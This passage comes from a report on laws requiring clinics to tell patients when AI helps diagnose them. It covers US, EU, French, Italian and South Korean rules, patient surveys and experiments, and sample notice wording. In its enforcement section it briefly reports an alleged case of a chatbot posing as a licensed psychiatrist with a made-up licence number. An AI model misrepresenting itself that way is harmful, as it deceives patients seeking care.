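No federal statute overrides, or pre-empts, the states' rules on telling patients. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal regulation already pre-empts laws like Colorado's where they conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports both moves and EPIC's reply that neither the president nor the commission has the power to pre-empt state law.

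Congress has that power, but its leading bill would probably not affect patient notification laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that the FRONTIER Act covers only developers who train very large models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It would limit the new duties states can place on those developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The bill preserves state rules for the organisations and people who use AI, and the notification laws apply to clinics and clinicians. In November one of its sponsors proposed preserving stronger state laws on developers too. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that there was still no comprehensive federal law in early December.

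States could still weaken their own enforcement to protect federal money. In his signing statement for HB 149, printed with the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025), Governor Greg Abbott anticipated a federal ban on state enforcement of AI rules. He wrote that if one came, he would instruct agencies to make sure Texas didn't lose federal funding.

### Why EU law misses most diagnostic software

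The EU AI Act requires clinics to tell people about some high-risk AI systems whose uses are listed in Annex III, such as emergency patient triage. This requirement doesn't cover most diagnostic software, which is usually high-risk only because it is a medical device.

Article 26(11) of the EU AI Act applies only to Annex III systems. If such a system makes or helps make decisions about people, the clinic must tell those people that the system is being used on them. Article 86, which is also limited to Annex III systems, gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in a decision that significantly affects them and that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

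Once the Annex III duties apply in December 2027, a hospital will have to tell the 61-year-old woman if software helps decide how urgently the emergency department should see her. Article 26(11) won't require the hospital to tell her if software finds a collapsed lung on her X-ray. This difference is hard to justify by risk, because a missed collapsed lung could harm her as much as the wrong place in the queue.

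Software that reorders X-rays in an emergency department is a borderline case of emergency triage. It ranks scans, but their order can also determine which patient gets treatment first. Annex III doesn't define emergency triage in enough detail to show whether the software qualifies, so a cautious hospital would include it in its notice.

Article 50 of the Act contains a separate rule for AI systems that interact directly with people. Vendors must design them so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The rule covers a chatbot that asks a patient about her symptoms, but not a program that only analyses her scan.

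The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to any system that processes a patient's data. Article 22 gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation that relies on an exception must tell people that it makes such decisions and give them meaningful information about the logic involved. The exceptions are narrower for decisions that use health data, which generally require the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

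A diagnosis that a radiologist makes after reading the scan isn't based solely on automated processing. But guidance from European data protection authorities requires the human involvement to be meaningful and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A patient could argue by analogy that an AI finding is the real decision when radiologists accept it almost without looking. The hospital with the rash tool, where reviewers overrode 1% of outputs although about 8% were wrong, would struggle to answer that argument.

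Article 22 is most relevant when no person takes part in a decision, as would happen if a breast screening programme used software to report normal scans without a radiologist. A correct normal result changes nothing for the woman, but if the software missed a cancer, she could lose the chance of early treatment. To be safe, the programme would tell women about the software and make sure it had their consent or a specific law to rely on.

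In the ordinary case, where a human reviews the AI's output, the GDPR still requires clinics to tell patients what they use personal data for and who receives it. A privacy notice may therefore mention an AI vendor, but a patient won't learn from it whether the vendor's software contributed to her diagnosis.

### National laws in France, Italy and South Korea

Some countries specifically require that patients be told about the use of AI. In France, article L. 4001-3 of the public health code, added by a bioethics law of August 2021, covers medical devices with algorithms that learned from large data sets. A health professional who decides to use one for prevention, diagnosis or care must make sure that the patient has been informed of this and, where relevant, knows the resulting interpretation.

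The second part goes further than any of the American state laws in the table because it covers what the AI found as well as the clinic's use of it. The French article also protects professionals' ability to review. They must have access to the patient data the algorithm used and to its results, and designers must make sure that users can understand how the algorithm works.

The article covers only medical devices, so it doesn't apply when a doctor consults a general chatbot that isn't one. It leaves the types of device and the conditions for their use to an order from the health minister, so its wording alone doesn't settle every case. It also sets no penalty of its own and doesn't specify what form the notice must take. France's general rule on informing patients excuses a professional from doing so when an emergency makes it impossible to wait.

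Italy's rule is shorter and broader. Article 7 of Law 132/2025, in force since October 2025, gives patients a right to be informed about the use of AI in their care. The right isn't limited to devices or to software that learned from data, and the clinic doesn't have to explain what the AI found. The same article limits AI to supporting diagnosis and treatment and reserves the decision for doctors. Italy therefore, like Texas, requires both a human decision and notice to the patient.

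South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires businesses that offer products or services based on high-impact or generative AI to notify users in advance, but it may not require anyone to tell patients. Businesses that fail to notify users face a fine of up to 30 million won. High-impact AI includes medical devices. The Act distinguishes users, who receive the AI product or service, from people affected by it. When a hospital buys diagnostic software, the hospital or doctor is more naturally the user, and the patient is an affected person. The vendor would then have to notify the hospital, but the hospital would have no matching duty to tell the patient.

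### One flagged scan under four sets of rules

Suppose the woman with chest pain has a CT scan and AI software flags a suspected clot in her lung. A radiologist opens the scan, sees the clot and reports it. An emergency doctor then recommends a blood thinner.

| Place | Must someone tell her about the AI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Very likely | The radiologist used AI for diagnostic purposes |
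| California | No, under AB 3030 | The flag is a prediction, and it went to the radiologist |
| EU law | Probably not | The software is a device outside Annex III, and a person made the decision |
| France | Yes, if the device is one the article covers | A professional used AI for diagnosis |

In Texas, the hospital could argue that triage software has no diagnostic purpose because it only changes the order of the queue. That argument is weak if the radiologist saw the flag before reading the scan and so knew what to look for. The duty to tell the patient falls on the radiologist, who may never meet her. The simplest solution is for the radiologist to mention the software in the report and for the emergency doctor to repeat that sentence to her. If AGG's reading of HB 149 is right, someone should also tell her on the day of the scan, or as soon as reasonably possible if she is too ill.

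If the radiologist had rejected the flag as a false alarm, the answers for Texas and France would be the same, because both laws depend on whether the professional used the AI, not on whether it made a difference. This makes the duty simple to apply, but patients must be told about many outputs that the doctor dismissed within seconds. A general notice that the department uses AI on its scans would avoid alarming patients about each one. That may be enough in Texas, where SB 1188 doesn't specify the form of disclosure, but in France the professional may also have to tell the patient about the interpretation.

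In California, a hospital that uses a language model to write to a patient about her scan result must include a disclaimer, unless a licensed person has read and reviewed the message. The disclaimer would tell her only that AI wrote the message, not that AI had flagged her scan.

If the emergency doctor had instead asked a general chatbot about the patient's symptoms, only Texas would clearly require the doctor to tell her. AB 3030 wouldn't apply because the answer went to the doctor, not the patient, and the French article wouldn't apply unless the chatbot was a medical device.

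### Enforcement so far

Manatt Health's survey reports no penalty or disciplinary action under any of these notification laws, although several of the laws were only weeks old when the survey appeared. The nearest case it describes is Pennsylvania's action in May 2026 against Character Technologies, whose chatbot allegedly presented itself as a licensed psychiatrist and gave a made-up licence number. The state accuses the company of practising medicine without a licence and is seeking a court order to stop it. No court had ruled that the company broke the law. The notification laws address a different problem, which is clinicians not telling patients that they use AI.

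A lack of reported penalties is weak evidence that clinics are complying. Patients who don't know that AI contributed to their diagnosis have no reason to complain that they weren't told, and a Texas provider that receives a warning under HB 149 can avoid court by correcting the problem within 60 days.

Under HB 149, the Texas attorney general can investigate a complaint by demanding a description of the AI system's purpose, inputs, outputs and known limitations, the measures used to judge its performance, and the safeguards in place after launch. A hospital that had kept the audit records described earlier could answer quickly. But the office can use this power only after someone submits a complaint through its website, and when patients never see the software, the complaint will often have to come from a member of staff.

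## What patients want to know and how to write the notice

Most laws that require clinics to tell patients about AI leave the wording to the clinic. Surveys help a clinic decide which uses to mention, and experiments give some idea of how patients will react.

### What patients say they want

Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults. Of these, 81% thought a clinic should tell them if it uses AI to analyse scans or make a diagnosis, and 80% thought so for explaining lab results. Most also thought a clinic should tell them about uses unrelated to their diagnosis, including taking notes (72%), prescription refills (64%) and scheduling (56%).

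Only 16% of respondents said that a doctor or other provider had used AI in their care, while 37% said none had and 46% weren't sure. Since most US hospitals run predictive software, many of the 37% are probably mistaken. Most respondents (53%) felt they had little or no say over whether a provider uses AI, and 63% wanted more say. A majority of every racial and ethnic group wanted to be told about AI in a diagnosis, including 86% of White adults, 72% of Hispanic adults and 64% of Black adults.

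Platt, Nong and colleagues found much the same in an earlier survey, *Public Attitudes Toward Notification of Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2024). They questioned 2,021 US adults in 2023, using a video to explain how AI is used in medicine. Of the respondents, 62.7% said it was "very true" that being notified was important to them, and only 4.8% did not find it important. The average answer was 3.39 on a four-point scale, compared with 3.15 on the same scale in an earlier study about being notified of how others use patients' health information.

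King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026) reports a similar preference among 2,093 British adults. For each of four possible uses of AI in the NHS, between 58% and 63% wanted the NHS to tell them in advance and let them opt out. These figures are lower than Pew's, but the British question combined notice with an opt-out, and some people may want only notice. According to King's Health Partners (2026), the NHS doesn't have to offer an opt-out in most circumstances, although AI scribes are an exception. The British public also overestimates how many family doctors use AI for clinical decisions. The average guess was 39%, but in a 2025 survey 8% of family doctors said they did.

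People who are already patients may feel more strongly. McGhee, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*, surveyed 226 people about to have a CT or MRI scan at a hospital in Alabama. About 90% wanted to know if AI was applied to their images, and 91% wanted a right to opt out. If the doctor disagreed with the AI, 90.5% wanted the report to explain why. But when asked how the doctor should proceed after a disagreement, 40% chose an answer in which the doctor doesn't directly tell them the AI's result. These inconsistent answers suggest that many patients haven't decided what they want, and two-thirds of those surveyed said they knew little or nothing about AI in medicine.

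A minority of patients would rather not be told about AI's role. In *Patients’, clinicians’ and developers’ perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence*, an interview study in heart care, some patients said that nobody had explained how their other tests worked, and they trusted clinicians to choose suitable tools. In *From resistance to reliance*, 5 of 18 radiologists saw no need to disclose AI if a radiologist reviews the result, while 10 thought patients should be informed and able to consent.

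### How people react when they are told

In most experiments, people think less of a doctor or a piece of advice once they learn that AI was involved. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed 2,280 people identical advice and varied only its stated source. Participants rated the advice less reliable and less empathetic when it was attributed to AI, or to a physician working with AI, than when it was attributed to a physician alone. They were also less willing to follow it.

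The same researchers then tested how people see a doctor who uses AI. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025) showed 1,276 US adults an advertisement for a family doctor that either did not mention AI or said the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment. On a five-point scale, mentioning diagnostic AI lowered ratings of the doctor's competence from 3.85 to 3.66, trustworthiness from 3.88 to 3.62, and willingness to make an appointment from 3.61 to 3.16. Mentioning administrative AI also lowered all the ratings, and the differences between the three kinds of AI could have been due to chance.

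A follow-up published in October 2026 suggests that the reaction extends to treatment. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, Reis, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared doctors who advertised using AI with doctors who advertised never using it. The 1,030 participants were less willing to book with the AI users or follow their treatment plans, and more likely to want a second opinion. The AI statement explained about 7% of the variation in willingness to follow the plan, a modest effect. The effect was stronger among people under 45, although the researchers hadn't planned that comparison.

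The choice of comparison matters a great deal here. Chen and Cui (2025), in *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients’ Trust*, gave 1,762 Americans one of four descriptions of the same doctor and asked how likely they would be to seek the doctor's help, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| What participants read about the doctor | Average intention to seek help |
|---|---|
| Doesn't use AI at all | 0.63 |
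| Nothing about AI | 0.50 |
| Uses AI, such as ChatGPT, moderately | 0.34 |
| Uses AI, such as ChatGPT, extensively | 0.30 |

When a clinic starts telling patients about its AI, it moves from the second row to the third, a drop of 0.16. The gap between the first and third rows is almost twice as large because people also like a promise to use no AI. The October 2026 experiment compared doctors who use AI with doctors who promise not to, so it probably overstates what a clinic would lose by disclosing its AI use. Naming ChatGPT may also have put people off more than naming a specialised medical tool would.

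The drop can be much smaller when people judge a service they have just received. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, sent 1,455 members of a Duke Health patient panel replies to imaginary patient questions. Each reply was written by an AI or a physician, and was labelled as AI-written, human-written or not at all, regardless of who wrote it. Readers preferred the AI's replies by 0.30 points on a five-point scale, but an AI label lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with a human label and by 0.09 compared with no label. With the AI label, 78% were satisfied, compared with 82% with the human label. The label's effect didn't depend on whether the message was about a refill or a possible cancer.

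How the doctor uses the AI also affects trust. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, asked people in Germany to imagine four visits to an eye clinic. In the first experiment, with 489 participants, trust in the doctor's decisions averaged 5.28 out of 7 without AI and 5.37 when software only highlighted features in the images. It was 5.00 when the software also suggested a diagnosis. Participants' willingness to follow the doctor's advice didn't differ significantly between these conditions.

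The second experiment, with 570 participants, varied when the doctor saw the AI's output. When the doctor looked at the images and the output together, trust was about 0.6 points lower with a suggested diagnosis than with highlighting alone. When the doctor formed an opinion first, the gap shrank to about 0.2 points and was no longer significant. Participants in this experiment were somewhat less willing to follow advice when the software had suggested a diagnosis, so the first experiment's reassuring result may not be reliable. Most participants in both experiments were in their twenties, younger than typical eye clinic patients.

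### Wanting to know and trusting less

People often want a fact because it could change their minds, so these findings are consistent even though patients ask for information that then lowers their opinion of the doctor. Someone buying a used car, for example, wants to know if it has been in an accident and will probably offer less if it has. Patients would have less reason to ask whether AI was used if the answer changed nobody's view of a diagnosis.

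The surveys and experiments also measure different things. Pew asked what a clinic should tell people, while the experiments asked what people thought of a particular doctor. Wanting to be told about AI use doesn't imply hostility to AI. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* covers 13,806 patients in 43 countries and reports that 57.6% had a generally positive view of AI in health care.

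Patients who lose trust become more cautious, which is sensible when a tool is often wrong, like the rash tool in the audit example, but harmful when the tool is accurate. A notice should therefore help patients judge how much to trust the AI.

Not telling patients about AI is also risky, because they may find out later. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) includes a patient who said they felt "violated" after an appointment in which the family doctor had used AI. The practice's website offered an opt-out, but nobody had mentioned it, and the patient would have shared less if they had known. The experiments that compare notice with silence don't measure this reaction, because their participants never discover what the clinic left out.

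All of these experiments used imagined doctors or messages, and patients who know their doctor may react less. In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, US focus group members generally expected that AI use wouldn't change their opinion of their own doctor, and some would think more highly of one who kept up with technology. In the King's College London survey, 54% of the 171 people who had seen a health professional use a chatbot in a consultation were comfortable with it, while 24% of everyone else were comfortable with the idea. Experience may have reassured the first group, or doctors may use chatbots more openly with patients who like the technology. *Is More Perceived Empathy Better?*, a November 2026 commentary on AI in patient communication, calls for trials that follow real patients and measure trust and adherence over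 time.

### Where and when to give notice

A clinic has four main places to tell patients about AI:

| Form | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| General notice at registration | Reaches every patient before any tool runs | Patients forget it, and it can't cover tools the clinic buys later |
| Notice with the test | Names the tool while the patient can still ask or object | Little use in an emergency |
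| Line in the report | Describes what happened to this patient's scan | Comes too late for a refusal |
| Conversation | The patient can ask questions | Takes time, and the doctor may know little about the tool |

For a planned test, the main notice should be the one that comes with the test, because the patient is thinking about that test and can still act. It can go out with the appointment letter, so that she can read it before she arrives. The registration notice is useful for tools that run on every patient, such as a sepsis alert. A conversation is worth the time when the AI's role is unusual or the diagnosis depends heavily on the AI.

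A notice given before the test can't include what the AI found, so some patients need to hear more afterwards. If the AI marked an area that the doctors judged harmless, and the patient will see the AI's result in her online record, the report should explain the difference. One sentence is often enough: "The AI marked a spot in your left breast, and two doctors checked it and found a harmless cyst."

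A clinic also has to decide who will answer patients' questions. A radiologist quoted by TechRound points out that radiologists don't always meet the patient, so the clinic should give staff at the front desk or the scanner a fuller explanation to hand out. The same radiologist warns that clinics can't always apply AI to some records and not others. Before a clinic prints an offer to switch the AI off, it should check that staff can do this for individual patients.

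### How much detail to include

Patients can't use twenty facts at once, so a notice has to leave most of them out. *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (Zhu, Stroud and colleagues, 2026) tested which facts matter most. The researchers showed 340 US patients pairs of labels for an imaginary smartwatch program that detects an irregular heartbeat, and asked which device they would trust and accept. Four facts raised the likelihood of trust by 14.1% to 19.3%: approval by a regulator, high accuracy, checking by the patient's own clinician, and what the AI adds to ordinary care.

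Information on data privacy and on managing malfunctions had less influence. Every label described how the device shared data, and the labels differed only in whether patients had to opt in or opt out, so this result doesn't show that patients don't care about privacy. The findings suggest that a notice with room for only a few facts should start with accuracy and review. But those facts belong there because patients can use them, so a clinic should include a disappointing accuracy figure as readily as a good one.

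The wording patients like best isn't always the most informative. When Cavalier and colleagues asked their panel to rank five disclosures for messages, the most popular first choice, with 33%, was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools". That disclosure doesn't mention AI, and it would mislead patients if the AI had written the whole message and Dr. T. had only approved it.

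Plain words and short sentences help patients understand the notice. The Flesch–Kincaid formula gives a rough US school grade for a text:

**grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59**

Health materials for US patients often aim for about a sixth-grade reading level. The formula for reading level measures only length, so a short sentence can score well even if it is vague. A good score also doesn't help patients who can't read English, who need a translation or someone to read the notice to them.

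### The Texas insurer's sample wording

*Texas physicians must disclose use of AI under new state rules*, from the Texas Medical Liability Trust, which insures doctors, offers sample notices for clinics to adapt. It also lists what a good notice contains: which AI tools the clinic uses, how it uses them, who reviews the output, what data the tools collect, how the clinic protects that data, and how patients can ask questions.

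The sample for imaging covers several of these. It states that the radiologist is responsible for the reading, mentions federal privacy rules and leaves space for contact details. Its weakest part is the central sentence, which tells patients that the radiologist "may use artificial intelligence (AI) software as a supportive tool". This doesn't tell a patient whether AI will read her scan, what it looks for or how often it is wrong. The sample doesn't mention what happens if she objects. Its six sentences score at about a grade 13 reading level, the first year of college, partly because "radiologist" and "interpretation" are long words.

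TMLT's sample for AI scribes is more specific about the patient's choice, since it has patients opt in and renew their consent every year. But it also mentions "natural language processing" and billing codes, which few patients need to know about. In the sample for clinics with multiple tools, the practice promises to explain how it uses them, but TMLT's wording doesn't name any.

### A short notice for an AI-assisted mammogram

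Suppose a screening programme used to have two radiologists read every mammogram and now follows the procedure from the Swedish trial, in which software scores each scan and most scans get one reader. A poor notice would be:

> As part of our commitment to quality care, artificial intelligence (AI) may be used in connection with your mammogram.

This sentence would be just as true if the software only booked appointments or if it cleared scans that no doctor had seen. The programme knows that it uses AI on nearly every scan and could easily say so instead of writing "may". The woman also can't do anything with the information, because the notice offers her no choice and no one to ask.

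A better notice takes eight sentences:

> We use artificial intelligence (AI) to help check mammograms. The AI gives each scan a score for signs of cancer. Two doctors read the scans with the highest scores, and one doctor reads the others. Doctors decide your result, not the AI. If you do not want us to use AI, tell us before your scan. Two doctors will then read it without AI, and your result may take a week longer. If you have questions, ask the person taking your mammogram or call the number on your letter.

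It scores at about grade 5. Each sentence has a purpose:

| Sentence | Why it is there |
|---|---|
| We use artificial intelligence (AI)… | States the use as a fact and names the test |
| The AI gives each scan a score… | Tells her what the software does, in words that need no technical knowledge |
| Two doctors read the scans… | Shows that the score affects her care |
| One doctor reads the others. | Admits that most women now get one reader |
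| Doctors decide your result… | Tells her a person reviews the scan, which matters to many patients |
| If you do not want us to use AI… | Gives her a choice and a deadline |
| Two doctors will then read it… | Tells her what she gets if she refuses, and what it costs her |
| If you have questions… | Gives her someone to ask on the day and a number to call before it |

The programme can offer a reading without AI because, as with second opinions, a few requests would use little of the reading time the software saves.

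The German experiments suggest that people would trust the result more if a doctor had formed an opinion before seeing the AI's. The notice leaves out this reassurance because it would be false. Radiologists in the Swedish procedure see the AI's score from the start, and the programme would have to change how they work before it could promise otherwise.

### A fuller version for a patient who asks

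The person taking the mammogram could hand this to a woman who wants to know more. It is written for a programme that has tested the software on its own past scans and runs it on its own computers.

> The AI is a computer program called Transpara. It learned from earlier mammograms and gives your scan a score from 1 to 10.
>
> If your score is 10, two doctors read your scan. If it is lower, one doctor does. Before we had the AI, two doctors read every scan. Doctors can see your score while they read. If it is 8 or more, the AI also marks areas for them to check.
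>
> A large study in Sweden tested this method. Screening with AI found about 81 of every 100 breast cancers. Screening by two doctors without AI found about 74. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. With both methods, about 15 of every 1,000 women without cancer had to come back for more tests.
>
> We also tested the AI on our own past scans. It gave low scores to a larger share of the cancers in women with dense breasts than in other women. If you have dense breasts, you may prefer to have two doctors read your scan.
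>
> The company that makes the AI does not receive your scan.
>
> No method finds every cancer. If you notice a lump or another change, see your doctor, even if your result was clear.
>
> After you get your result, you can ask for another doctor to read your scan without seeing the AI's score.

The first paragraph names the product so the patient can look it up, and explains where the score comes from. The second gives the cut-off, so she knows exactly when she gets a second reader, and the comparison with the old system shows her what has changed. A woman worried that doctors will defer to the AI needs to know that they see the score and, on some scans, the AI's marks.

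The sentence about the study gives the source of the figures so that she doesn't mistake them for the programme's own results. The two detection figures show what the AI adds. They are given as numbers out of 100 because many people find these easier to compare than percentages with decimals. Without the sentence about harmless cancers, the comparison would make the AI look better than the trial can prove. The recall figure is included because she will probably wonder whether the extra detection comes with more false alarms.

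The trial was in Sweden, so the patient also has reason to ask whether the software works in this clinic. She can learn that from the local test. The result for dense breasts, which is invented for this example, belongs in the notice because it could change what she chooses, though a clinic might be tempted to leave it out. The suggestion that follows explains how she can use the result.

The sentence about the company addresses a common worry about privacy. If the company did receive scans, the programme would have to say so and explain how long the company keeps them. The advice about lumps and the warning that every method misses some cancers are the most important parts of the leaflet for a woman's safety, because a clear result can lead her to ignore a symptom. The last sentence offers a second opinion to a woman who accepted the AI but later has doubts.

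Before printing either version, the programme should test it with a few dozen women, including some who read little or speak another language at home. Staff could ask them after their scans whether AI was used, who decided their result and what they could have done if they objected. Their answers would show whether the notice had informed them, which it can easily fail to do. Digital Health News' *Patients call for transparency around the use of AI in healthcare* reports a small Patients Association survey in which 49% of the 243 respondents thought AI had been used in their care, but only 10% said anyone had clearly told them.
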